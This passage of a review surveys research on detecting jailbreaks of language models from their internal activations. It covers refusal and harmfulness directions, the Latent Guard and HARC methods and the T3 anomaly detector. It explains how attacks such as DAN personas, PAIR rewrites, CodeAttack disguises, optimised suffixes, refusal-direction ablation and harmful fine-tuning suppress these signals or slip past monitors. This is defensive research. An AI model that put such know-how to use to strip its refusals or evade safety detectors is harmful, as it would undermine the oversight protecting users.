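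Activations of similar magnitude can still point in different directions, so Kadali and Papalexakis also looked for patterns across whole activations. At each layer, they stacked the activations into a three-way array of prompts, token positions and vector entries. They then used tensor decomposition to approximate the array as a sum of 20 simple patterns, giving each prompt one weight per pattern. A lightweight classifier trained on these weights separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts well in all eight models, even at early layers. Their earlier workshop paper, *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?* (2025), had reported distinct layer-wise behaviour in two models.

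Three of the eight models were base models, which had learned to predict text but had no instruction or safety training. Any separation in their activations cannot depend on a learned refusal, although a base model may still represent harmful subjects. The separation may also reflect the form of the prompts. The jailbreaks in the dataset were mostly instructions to adopt a persona, play a role or ignore safety rules, and a model can represent that style without assessing harm. Prompt length could also contribute. Kadali and Papalexakis padded prompts to a common length, so if the jailbreaks were longer, late token positions would hold real text for the jailbreaks and padding for many of the other prompts.

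The experiments did not include optimised suffixes or automated rewriting. The classifier was trained on labelled jailbreaks, so its success is not evidence that a detector trained only on harmless data would work.

### Uncertainty along the prompt

Most of these measurements compress a prompt into one token or a set of averages. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, instead examined how the model's uncertainty changes from one token to the next. They used a technique called the logit lens, which passes an intermediate activation directly to the model's output step and so yields a provisional probability p(v) for every possible next token v. The entropy at that point is

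H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Entropy is low when the model assigns most of the probability to a few tokens and high when it spreads probability over many. Repeating the calculation at each token position gives a sequence of entropies for each layer.

Kendall's τ measures the trend in such a sequence by comparing every pair of positions. It is the number of pairs that rise minus the number that fall, divided by the total number of pairs. The sequence 5, 3, 4, 2 has six pairs, of which one rises and five fall, so τ = −4/6 ≈ −0.67. A simpler measure, which Nikolenko and colleagues call monotonicity, is the share of steps between neighbouring tokens that go in a chosen direction. They set that direction separately for each model, choosing down for Llama and Qwen and up for Gemma.

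About 69% of the way through the layers, monotonicity separated harmful prompts from ordinary harmless ones with a mean AUROC of 0.941 on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 0.759 on Gemma-7B. Kendall's τ was weaker on Llama and Qwen but more consistent across the three models, ranging from 0.752 to 0.798. Average entropy was inconsistent, with an AUROC in one comparison of 0.889 on Qwen and 0.617 on Gemma.

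Nikolenko and colleagues find the signal mainly between 50% and 85% of the model's depth, which roughly matches the layers where MTK finds jailbreaks nearest to harmful requests. They also report that the signal weakens at the final layer. The AUROC of τ fell clearly on Llama, from 0.798 to 0.718, but only slightly on Qwen, from 0.752 to 0.743.

These results are weaker evidence about jailbreaks than the study's subtitle, *Detecting Jailbreaks from Entropy Dynamics*, suggests. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which contain mainly undisguised harmful requests. Nikolenko and colleagues did not check whether any prompt led the model to give a harmful answer, so the study cannot distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Two of the three models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-7B, were base models.

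Changing the reference set changed the results greatly. When Nikolenko and colleagues used the harmless half of JailbreakBench, a jailbreak benchmark, as the harmless prompts, monotonicity did worse than guessing on all three models. These prompts cover subjects close to those of harmful requests. For example, one asks how to dispose of hazardous medical waste.

| Model | AUROC against ordinary harmless prompts | AUROC against JailbreakBench's harmless prompts |
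|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

On each model, the harmless prompts from JailbreakBench tended to score as more "harmful" than the harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the score reflects how a prompt is composed, not whether it is harmful, and they describe it as a comparison with a chosen reference set. Length could explain part of the reversal. The JailbreakBench examples they print are single short sentences, as AdvBench requests typically are, while ordinary chat prompts vary much more. Nikolenko and colleagues list prompt length among the influences on entropy and leave a comparison with length-based detectors to future work.

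MTK's low false positive rate on sensitive questions may be due to its reference set, which included similar harmless questions. The entropy score had no way to adjust to such questions. This suggests that a detector's tolerance of sensitive subjects depends heavily on whether its designer included harmless questions about them.

None of the four designs matched jailbreaks with harmless prompts on length, format and topic at once. A fair comparison would put harmless requests inside the same templates as the harmful ones. Without that comparison, a detector that seems to detect harm may be responding to surface cues such as length or format.

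### From correlation to cause

Even if a separation survived such matching, it would not show that the model complies because of the difference. *JailbreakLens* (2024) found a strong correlation, across five models and seven jailbreak strategies, between how far a jailbreak shifts the model's representation of harm and how much it changes the activity of key components, but some other feature of the prompt could cause both changes.

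Lin and colleagues changed GCG's objective so that its search moved the prompt's activation towards the harmless cluster. The attack's success rate rose from 41% to 69% on Llama-2-7B and from 26% to 62% on Llama-2-13B, which supports the idea that this movement helps attacks succeed. But the same change to AutoDAN had mixed effects, including a drop in success rate from 60% to 46% on Gemma-7B. Prompts could also move close to the harmless centre and still fail. On Llama-2-7B, the modified GCG's failed prompts averaged 32.6 units from the centre, closer than the ordinary GCG's successful ones at 45.5. Some of these prompts may have failed because they had lost their original meaning, since Lin and colleagues counted off-topic answers as failures. The search can also alter many other aspects of the activation, because it works by rewriting the prompt.

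Kadali and Papalexakis used a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose refusal behaviour had already been removed, and skipped every layer at which their classifier estimated the probability of a jailbreak to be above 0.7. With those layers skipped, 78 of 100 jailbreak prompts produced no harmful answer, and 6 of 100 harmless prompts received disrupted answers. Skipping only the attention components stopped 61 of the jailbreaks and disrupted 8 harmless answers.

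These counts describe the altered model's answers, not a detector's recall and false positive rate. Kadali and Papalexakis counted truncated, repetitive or incoherent text as a successful defence against a jailbreak, and they give no count for the same prompts with every layer in place. The counts also do not establish that the skipped layers cause jailbreaks, a caveat that Kadali and Papalexakis give for layers with high separability. The classifier chose which prompts had layers skipped, so answers to jailbreaks would be disrupted more often than answers to harmless prompts even if skipping layers merely damaged the model's output in general. Skipping the same number of randomly chosen layers on the same prompts would help to tell these explanations apart.

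## Experiments that separate harmfulness from refusal

Adding or removing a vector in a model's activations is a more direct test of its effect on the answer than recording the activations. Such experiments first found a direction that controls refusal, and later found another that behaves like an assessment of harm. Some jailbreaks weaken only the refusal signal, so a detector could still read the harmfulness signal, but others weaken both.

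### One direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested 13 chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. For each model they averaged the activations of 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at every template token after the instruction. The harmful average minus the harmless average gave a candidate vector r for each layer and token. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on separate instructions, using two interventions:

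- Addition replaces an activation x with x + r at one layer, for every token.
- Ablation replaces x with x − r̂(r̂ᵀx) at every layer and token, where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. This removes the part of the activation that lies along r.

Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench. Ablating the refusal direction largely stopped these refusals, while adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma-7B replied that such information could be dangerous.

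Editing the weights so that no layer writes along r can also make the ablation permanent. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Qwen-7B gave harmful answers to 79.2%. The edited Llama-2-7B did so for 79.9% without its default system prompt but only 22.6% with it, so removing one direction does not always remove refusal.

Arditi and colleagues also examined how one optimised suffix affects activation along the refusal direction in Qwen-1.8B. They ran 128 harmful instructions alone, with the suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token, the optimised suffix reduced the activation's similarity to the refusal direction to about the level of harmless instructions, while the random suffixes left it high. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction normally attended to the harmful instruction, but they attended mainly to the optimised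 suffix when it was present.

A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), computed separate directions for 11 types of refusal, including refusals over safety, missing capabilities and underspecified requests, and found that the directions differed. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. One direction may therefore be enough to control refusal, even if several represent it.

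It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues call it a refusal direction but acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger". The yoga answer could mean that the model had come to treat yoga as dangerous, or that it refused without doing so and gave a typical excuse. The data could not distinguish between these explanations, because the models refused almost every harmful instruction and accepted almost every harmless one.

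### Two token positions

Distinguishing harmfulness from refusal requires requests that are harmful but accepted, or harmless but refused. Zhao and colleagues collected both kinds for Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. The harmless requests include a question about how to "strangle" options, which is a financial strategy.

At each layer, they first computed the average activation of two ordinary groups, refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones. They then scored the activation h of each exceptional request by its cosine similarity to the two averages:

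s(h) = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_accepted harmless)

A positive score means the activation is closer to the refused harmful requests. The table shows which group the exceptional requests were closer to on average.

| Request | At the last instruction token | At the final prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

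The requests' activations group by harmfulness at the last instruction token, but a few template tokens later they group by whether the model refuses. Grouping by refusal appears from early layers in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, but only in deeper layers in Llama-2-7B. The last instruction token was the only one of the neighbouring tokens tested where both accepted harmful requests and refused harmless requests grouped by harmfulness in all three models.

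The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, as did some of the accepted harmless ones. A shared style could therefore explain why these groups lie together at the last instruction token, but not why they separate at the final prompt token.

This result allows another reading of the map by Lin and colleagues, in which successful jailbreaks moved towards the harmless cluster at the last input token. Zhao and colleagues point out that jailbreaks and harmless prompts may have similar activations there because the model accepts both, so the similarity doesn't establish that the model has mistaken a jailbreak for a harmless request.

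They define the two directions at layer l as differences between group averages:

v_harm(l) = μ_harmful(l, last instruction token) − μ_harmless(l, last instruction token)

v_refuse(l) = μ_refused(l, final prompt token) − μ_accepted(l, final prompt token)

On Llama-2-7B, the average cosine similarity between these directions was only about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. For comparison, the activations of new requests had an average similarity to the refusal direction of 0.57 when the model refused the request and −0.14 when it accepted.

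How much the harmfulness and refusal directions differ depends on the layer and the model. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed the same kind of directions for Llama-3.1-8B and found them closely aligned around layer 12, then increasingly distinct in layers 20 to 28. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the similarity between the two directions stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 in most layers.

Adding either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, Llama-3-8B refused 94% of them with the harmfulness direction added at layer 9 and 100% with the refusal direction added at layer 11. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on the other two models. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the harmfulness signal contributes to refusal but is not always sufficient to cause it.

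### The reply inversion task

Since the harmfulness and refusal directions can both cause refusal, counting refusals cannot tell them apart. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which judging a request harmful should produce an agreeable word. They put the request in a sentence about what a user wants, asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not.

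Qwen2-7B normally answers "No" for harmless requests and "Certainly" for harmful ones. For harmless requests, steering it along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering it along the refusal direction generally left the answer as "No". For harmful requests, steering against the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but steering against the refusal direction did not. Tests on Llama-3-8B and with other wordings of the question gave similar results.

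Steering along the harmfulness direction makes the model more likely to answer "Certainly" and more likely to refuse ordinary requests. A change in how the model assesses harm explains both effects. A direction that simply favoured agreement could explain the first, but it should reduce refusals. The "Certainly" answers alone don't prove that the model's judgement changed, because steering against the refusal direction also tended to produce them for harmless requests.

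The comparison between the directions is harder to interpret because Zhao and colleagues added them to different tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question about harm, but the refusal direction to the whole input, including the closing template tokens. If the refusal direction both raised the assessed harm and pushed the reply towards "No", the second effect could have hidden the first.

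They also applied the refusal direction to the instruction tokens alone. On Qwen2-7B, this had almost no effect on the answers for harmful requests in either direction. This supports the claim that the refusal direction does not control the judgement of harm, although a vector taken from template tokens may have little influence on request tokens.

The harmfulness direction also differs between kinds of harm. On Qwen2-7B, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to those for other categories, while the category's refusal direction had an average similarity of 0.89 to the other refusal directions. When Zhao and colleagues steered against the category's own harmfulness direction, the answer changed to "No" for every request in the category. Steering against the adult content direction had the same effect. The political campaigning direction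 changed the answer for 32% of the requests, and an average over all categories changed it for 52%. A detector built on one average direction could therefore miss some kinds of harm.

When a harmfulness direction is read from a single token, a prompt's score can also depend on how the prompt ends. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the instruction's last token explained prompts' positions along such a direction in 71 of 75 runs. However, the ending accounts for only part of the signal. After the researchers subtracted the average score for each ending token, models trained in the same way still broadly agreed on which prompts scored higher, with a mean corrected correlation of 0.74 in one group of training recipes.

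### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues next measured both signals in successful jailbreaks. They averaged the score s over all layers, using the last instruction token for harmfulness and the final prompt token for refusal. They call the results the model's "beliefs", though each only measures which of two group averages an activation is closer to.

Optimised suffixes and jailbreak templates generally pushed the refusal score below zero, but in some cases the harmfulness score stayed high. Some persuasion prompts had negative harmfulness scores, so by this measure the model represented them as harmless.

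Their detector, Latent Guard, uses only the harmfulness score. It computes the group averages from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples and flags any prompt with a positive score. It needs no separate model because it uses activations that the protected model already computes. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each detector classified correctly.

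| Protected model | Detector | Suffix attacks | Persuasion | Templates | Harmless but refused | Harmful but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.9 |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Latent Guard | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 78.5 | 59.3 |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 99.2 | 6.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 | 91.6 | 54.6 |
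| | Llama Guard 3 | 97.8 | 17.8 | 91.4 | 50.0 | 59.4 |

Latent Guard did better than Llama Guard 3 in 11 of the 15 comparisons and worse in three. Its largest advantage was on persuasion attacks, but it still missed 58.4% of them on Llama-2-7B. On Qwen2-7B it caught only 53.5% of template attacks, far fewer than Llama Guard 3. The jailbreak figures measure recall only on attacks that had succeeded against the protected model. Because the prompts therefore differ between models, comparisons between models are less reliable.

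Latent Guard's false positive rate on harmless but refused requests ranges from 0% to 21.5%. These requests all contain alarming words, so they are a demanding test but not typical traffic. The rates also depend on setting the threshold at zero, and Zhao and colleagues note that the best threshold may be different because the groups overlap.

Latent Guard did much worse on text from other sources. On ToxicChat, a dataset of real messages to a chatbot, it caught 34.0% of the unsafe messages with Qwen2-7B's activations and 31.7% with Llama-3-8B's. Llama Guard 3 caught 47.2% and had fewer false positives than either version. With Llama-2-7B's activations, Latent Guard caught 72.7% of the unsafe messages but also flagged 64.7% of the safe ones.

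That high false positive rate matters for interpreting another of their tests, which used harmful text that OpenAI had assembled to evaluate moderation systems. Without further examples, Latent Guard caught between 79.8% and 94.1% of the text in each category with Llama-2-7B, but between 20.0% and 52.9% with the other two models. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama-2-7B's more uniform representation of different harms. A simpler possibility is that the Llama-2-7B detector flags most unfamiliar text, safe or harmful. The published scores for this test cover only unsafe text, so they cannot rule this out.

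Adding a small number of examples from the new source, such as 50 from one category, raised the detection rate to at least 80% in every category for all three models. So in practice the detector, like other harmfulness probes, needs examples that resemble the harmful text it will be used on.

### After harmful fine-tuning

An attacker with access to the weights can remove refusals by fine-tuning the model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Zhao and colleagues tested whether this also removes the harmfulness signal. They generated compliant answers by steering the model against its refusal direction, then fine-tuned it on 50 to 400 such pairs. The model began to accept harmful requests that were not in the training data, but their harmfulness scores hardly changed, so Latent Guard would still flag them.

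Another result from this experiment complicates the division between the two token positions. After the fine-tuning, the model accepted both harmless and harmful requests. Steering along the difference between their average activations at the final prompt token still made the model refuse harmless requests at a high rate. If that token encoded only the decision whether to refuse, this difference should have been small or unrelated to refusal. The token evidently retains information that can drive refusal even when the model is about to comply.

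The test covers only narrow fine-tuning that did not target the harmfulness signal. An attacker who knew about Latent Guard could also train the model to suppress the score.

### Three attacks and the model's answer

Chua and colleagues examined three other attacks and also measured the signals in the model's answer. DAN ("do anything now") tells the model to adopt an unrestricted persona, PAIR rewrites the request, and CodeAttack disguises it as a programming task. The table shows the position of successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, mainly at layer 27.

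| Attack | Harmfulness at the last instruction token | Refusal at the final prompt token | Harmfulness during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR | Suppressed, below harmless prompts | Present | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

PAIR is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model processes the prompt. It fits better with the abstract's claim that attacks suppress either harmfulness or refusal. But if successful PAIR prompts activate the refusal direction and the model still complies, a strong refusal signal at that layer is not enough to produce a refusal. The signal may come too late in the network to affect whether the model refuses, or the direction may respond to something else in PAIR's wording.

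The harmfulness result for PAIR also has more than one explanation. Chua and colleagues suggest that PAIR's rewrites resemble educational or safety-conscious questions, so the model represents them as even less harmful than ordinary questions. But they computed their directions from 300 short harmful requests in AdvBench and 300 conversational harmless prompts in UltraChat, so the score might partly reflect PAIR's conversational style. The same objection applies to probes in general.

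The pattern does not hold exactly in Qwen-2.5-7B. *HARC* describes DAN and PAIR as having moderate to high values along both directions in that model, but elsewhere reports negative harmfulness for PAIR on both models. The CodeAttack results are more consistent, since its prompts overlap with harmless ones on both models.

To measure harmfulness in the answer, Chua and colleagues averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of response: harmless answers, refusals, and harmful answers obtained by ablating the refusal direction. They subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a response harmfulness direction, and the harmful average from the refusal one to get a response refusal direction. Answers to DAN and PAIR had high values on both, similar to those for plain harmful requests. Answers to CodeAttack differed from harmless ones but had weaker values than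 answers to DAN and PAIR. Elsewhere the paper describes CodeAttack as looking harmless even during the answer, so it is uncertain whether its harmfulness signal recovers there.

These readings are favourable because Chua and colleagues plotted each kind of prompt at the answer token where the signal peaked. A detector would have to find that token without being told the type of attack. The response refusal direction is also hard to interpret, since it was strongly active while the model was writing harmful answers. Chua and colleagues conclude that the signal arrives too late to stop an answer the model has already begun. If they are right, the direction represents something associated with refusal, such as a reason to refuse, rather than the decision itself.

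The harmfulness signal probably recovers because the model is by then processing its own harmful text, usually without the disguise. A detector can use the recovered signal, but the signal's recovery does not show that the model had identified the request as harmful before it started to answer.

*HARC* (harmfulness and refusal coupling) fine-tunes the model so that harmful requests activate the harmfulness and refusal directions together. Chua and colleagues had another model rate how harmful the answers to attacks were, and rescaled the average rating to run from 0 to 1. Over four attacks, HARC lowered this score from 0.430 to 0.092 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.632 to 0.133 on Qwen-2.5-7B. Ordinary refusal training on the same data lowered it to 0.157 on Llama and 0.257 on Qwen, and made the models refuse many more harmless questions.

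The method improved results least on CodeAttack, from 0.350 to 0.290 on the Llama model. The proposed explanation is that CodeAttack prompts carry too little harmfulness signal for the training to strengthen. However, in a test of the method's components, adding the coupling only at the prompt lowered CodeAttack's rating from 0.390 to 0.270. Training on the harmfulness signal can evidently change how the model responds to these prompts even when they carry little of that signal.

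Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples was enough to undo *HARC*'s protection. This is compatible with the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which the harmfulness score persisted, because fine-tuning may break the connection between the harmfulness signal and refusal without erasing the signal.

### Evidence that jailbreaks lower the harmfulness signal

Earlier work suggested the opposite. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) studied 25 types of jailbreak on Qwen1.5-14B, MPT-7B and two Vicuna models. They computed a harmfulness direction from 352 harmful questions and harmless rewrites that kept most of the words and sentence structure. These pairs match more closely than prompts from AdvBench and UltraChat, so fewer differences in style can affect the direction.

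On most of the models, successful jailbreaks had a lower harmfulness signal than the same questions without a jailbreak. The reduction was largest on Vicuna-13B and much smaller on MPT-7B. Jailbreaks that reduced the signal more were not clearly more successful. The two that tended to reduce it most both hid the question among unrelated writing tasks. One of these, which placed the question among requests for poems, succeeded only 32.7% of the time on Vicuna-13B. On Qwen1.5-14B, an "evil confidant" persona reduced the signal less but succeeded 96.9% of the time.

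The choice of token may explain much of the disagreement with the later studies. Ball and colleagues' "last instruction token" is the tag that marks the end of the instruction, so it is part of the chat template. If models represent refusal at that tag, as the clustering experiment suggests, some of the apparent loss of harmfulness could be a loss of refusal. When Ball and colleagues recomputed the direction from activations averaged over all instruction tokens, the apparent loss was smaller on every model except MPT-7B. It did not disappear, so the token position is probably not the whole explanation.

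Different types of jailbreak also have partly the same effect on the model. For each type, Ball and colleagues averaged the changes in activations that the jailbreak caused to get a single vector. On Qwen1.5-14B, subtracting any one type's vector reduced the average success rate of previously successful jailbreaks to less than 0.5%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size reduced it to 61.3%. When the model was given undisguised harmful questions, adding the vector from GCG suffixes to its activations produced harmful answers to 92.9% of them, while adding a random vector produced none.

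This is causal evidence for a common component, but it does not show that the loss of harmfulness is the cause. The vectors come from the same template tag, so they could work by reducing refusal. Ball and colleagues describe their harmfulness measurements as correlational.

### What "the model still knows" can mean

Together, the experiments support a claim about only some attacks, at only some tokens. The table shows the state of the harmfulness signal, which is what matters for a probe.

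| Attack | Before the answer, at the last instruction token | During the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes | Usually above Latent Guard's threshold (91–100%) | Not tested |
| Templates and personas | Always above it on two Llama models, about half the time on Qwen2-7B; DAN also retains the signal on Llama-3.1-8B | Strong for DAN |
| Persuasion | Above it in 42–75% of cases, depending on the model | Not tested |
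| PAIR | Lower than for harmless prompts on Llama-3.1-8B | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Close to harmless prompts | Moderate or weak |

At the last instruction token, the claim holds best for suffixes and for templates on Llama models, where the request stays readable in the prompt. It is weakest for CodeAttack and PAIR, which disguise or reword the request, and persuasion falls in between. At the final prompt token, a low refusal score does not indicate whether the model still represents the request as harmful.

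Even where the signal survives, saying that the model "knows" a request is harmful can mean several things. A detector needs only the weakest meaning, that harm can be predicted from the activation. The reply inversion task supports a stronger one, because changing the signal changes the model's answer to a question about harm. In that sense, the direction is part of how the model judges a request and doesn't merely correlate with harmful text.

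But Zhao and colleagues established this with plain requests, then used a related score to interpret jailbreaks. A high score on a role-play template does not guarantee that the model would answer "Certainly" when asked whether the template could cause harm. The missing step is to ask the model the same question about successful jailbreaks from each family and check whether its answers agree with the score.

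In the strongest sense, saying that the model "knows" a request is harmful would mean that it recognises the harm and complies anyway. A steerable direction is not enough evidence for this, because steering shows the effect of changing an activation, not how the model used the original activation when it complied. The harmfulness signal might be present at one token while the attention heads that drive refusal attend to other tokens, as happened with the adversarial suffix on Qwen-1.8B. In that case, it is more accurate to say that the information is present but refusal does not depend on it.

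A defence can either read the harm representation or steer with it. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied attacks in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. A monitor that read the harm representation caught every attacked harmful prompt in the test with no false positives. Adding the harm direction during the answer worked less well on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The best settings restored refusal of 71–83% of harmful requests but also made the model refuse 40–50% of harmless ones. These false refusals are consistent with the direction being connected to harm, because adding it makes harmless requests look harmful too.

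A harmfulness signal that survives a jailbreak could also help an anomaly detector. Harmfulness and refusal scores normally rise and fall together, so a prompt with a high harmfulness score and a low refusal score is unusual even if neither score is extreme. Suppose both scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across a reference set of harmless and refused harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.9. A refused harmful request at (1.5, 1.5) has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.5 from the mean, while a jailbreak at (1.5, −1.5) has a distance of about 6.7.

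DAN would stand out on Llama-3.1-8B because it combines high harmfulness with low refusal. PAIR has the opposite mismatch, low harmfulness with high refusal, but so do harmless questions that a model wrongly refuses. A detector that flagged this mismatch would flag those questions too. CodeAttack has low values on both, like an ordinary harmless prompt, so a detector using only these two scores would not detect it before the model begins to answer.

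## Tests of anomaly detectors on unseen jailbreaks

Four detectors published between December 2025 and February 2026 are designed to catch kinds of jailbreak absent from their training data, but only one is trained on harmless prompts alone. The others need harmful requests, as MTK does, or examples of other jailbreaks. Each was tested on its own set of harmless prompts, and the results for two give accuracy instead of recall at a stated false positive rate.

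### How Trust The Typical scores a prompt

Of these detectors, only T3, from *Trust The Typical*, uses no harmful data. Ganguly and colleagues drew its reference set of about 40,000 prompts equally from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, three collections of instructions and conversations. Their appendix lists a fourth source, hh-rlhf, which they elsewhere describe as containing extensive toxic content.

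Three sentence encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) each turn a prompt into a vector, which T3 scales to length 1. T3 does not use the protected model's activations, so its results are direct evidence about whether jailbreaks are unusual as text, but only indirect evidence about whether they produce unusual activations in the model.

T3 then compares neighbourhoods. Suppose there are m reference prompts and n new prompts in a batch. The neighbourhood of a reference prompt is the ball around it that just reaches its k-th nearest reference prompt. The neighbourhood of a new prompt reaches its k-th nearest prompt in the batch. For each encoder, T3 computes four features of a new prompt:

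- Precision is 1 if the prompt falls inside at least one reference neighbourhood, and 0 otherwise.
- Density is the number of reference neighbourhoods that contain the prompt, divided by km.
- Recall is the share of reference prompts that fall inside the new prompt's neighbourhood. (This is unrelated to a detector's recall.)
- Coverage is 1 if at least one reference prompt falls inside the new prompt's neighbourhood, and 0 otherwise.

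Three encoders give 12 features. T3 fits a one-class model to the features of harmless prompts and flags new prompts that fit it badly. The model is either a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters, or a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around most of the data.

Ganguly and colleagues prove that when new and reference prompts come from the same distribution, the recall feature averages k/n, density averages 1/m, and coverage averages at most 1 − (1 − k/n)^m. Precision approaches 1 as the reference set grows. They also show that some of these averages shift when the distributions differ. For example, if a share α of harmful prompts lies where harmless prompts never occur, average precision approaches 1 − α. These results concern averages over many prompts, so they don't guarantee any particular detection rate for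 individual attacks.

The recall feature averages k/n because a reference prompt is as likely as each of the other n − 1 prompts in the batch to be among the k nearest to the new prompt. This holds whenever those other prompts are harmless, whatever the new prompt is. For a single attack in a batch of harmless prompts, the recall feature therefore also averages k/n, and coverage is the same as for a harmless prompt. Both features can expose an attack only when the batch contains other unusual prompts near it, which make its neighbourhood too small to include many reference prompts.

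T3 depends heavily on those two features. On four sets of toxic or otherwise harmful text, its reported error rate was between 0.1% and 1.6% with all the features. Without those two, using only precision and density, it rose to between 21% and 35%. In a service where attacks are rare, T3's error rate may be closer to the higher range.

### What T3 catches

Ganguly and colleagues describe that error rate as the false positive rate at 95% recall, but their published numbers fit the reverse definition, the share of harmful prompts missed when the detector flags 5% of safe ones. In one test with 46 jailbreaks and 250 safe prompts, the reported rate is 4.35%, which matches 2 of the 46 jailbreaks but no whole number of the 250 safe prompts. The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall for the class a detector is supposed to find, also fit. Several of the weakest detectors have an F1 of 0.833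 on a test with 1,500 safe and 600 toxic prompts, which is the score for accepting every prompt if "safe" is the class to find. The table below uses the reverse definition and lists results for the Gaussian mixture first and the SVM second.

| Harmful test prompts | Source of safe test prompts | AUROC | Harmful prompts missed at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | General mix | 0.968 / 0.958 | 15.8% / 17.3% |
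| HarmBench | General mix | 0.758 / 0.810 | 67.0% / 58.5% |
| MaliciousInstruct | General mix | 0.828 / 0.759 | 59.0% / 68.0% |
| JailbreakBench | General mix | 0.759 / 0.862 | 53.6% / 45.4% |
| BeaverTails | General mix | 0.728 / 0.608 | 78.5% / 87.6% |
| XSTest | General mix | 0.679 / 0.580 | 81.4% / 87.6% |
| WildGuardMix, human-labelled part | General mix | 0.862 / 0.888 | 38.1% / 36.6% |
| HILL | Dolly | 0.980 / 0.978 | 4.3% / 4.3% |
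| OR-Bench, toxic part | OR-Bench, safe part | 0.911 / 0.934 | 22.2% / 25.2% |

Ganguly and colleagues present the first six sets as adversarial and jailbreaking benchmarks, but AdvBench, HarmBench and MaliciousInstruct consist mainly of direct harmful requests, which a safety-trained model usually refuses by itself. T3 had the highest AUROC of the detectors compared on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, but at least one other detector scored higher on each of the other four sets.

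Mahalanobis distance, applied to the vectors from one of the encoders, had an AUROC of 0.27 on the same AdvBench requests. These requests tended to lie closer to the reference mean than safe prompts did, so flagging prompts far from the mean would have done worse than chance. T3 may have succeeded because AdvBench requests resemble one another, which would make their neighbourhoods within a batch small. If so, T3 may have detected the repetitiveness of the benchmark.

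HILL is a more relevant test because its prompts are real jailbreaks, which rephrase harmful demands as questions from a supposed student. The detector caught 44 of 46, which is impressive for fluent text. But the safe prompts all came from Dolly, which also supplied the test's 1,250 reference prompts, so a detector that flagged anyone who claimed to be studying chemistry could have done as well. Ruling that out would require testing on harmless questions from students.

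WildGuardMix contains both plain and adversarial prompts. Ganguly and colleagues counted every adversarial prompt as harmful, even when the request itself was labeled harmless, so T3 scored higher for flagging a harmless question inside a role-play template. This is a fair way to score a detector of unusual form, but it leaves out the false alarms that real users would notice.

The OR-Bench test measures over-refusal, the tendency to reject safe requests that sound dangerous. For this test, Ganguly and colleagues replaced T3's general reference set with 3,500 safe OR-Bench prompts and tested on another 1,500. The result shows that T3 can separate sensitive but safe questions from toxic ones after seeing thousands of the safe ones. The test did not measure how many safe questions T3 would flag with its general reference set. The one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had a worse AUROC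 than T3, at 0.891, but a better error rate, at 14.8%, and needed no OR-Bench examples.

T3 and every other method did no better than chance on hh-rlhf, with AUROCs of about 0.5. The task was to separate preferred from rejected answers to the same conversation. Ganguly and colleagues attribute T3's failure to toxic text in the preferred answers, which served as the reference set. The two kinds of answer were also nearly identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, and theory rules out reliable detection when they overlap in this way.

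The method is fast enough to scan a model's output as well as its prompts. Checking the text every 20 tokens slowed generation by 1.5% for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000, but the experiment measured only speed.

### Subtracting the distance to known attacks

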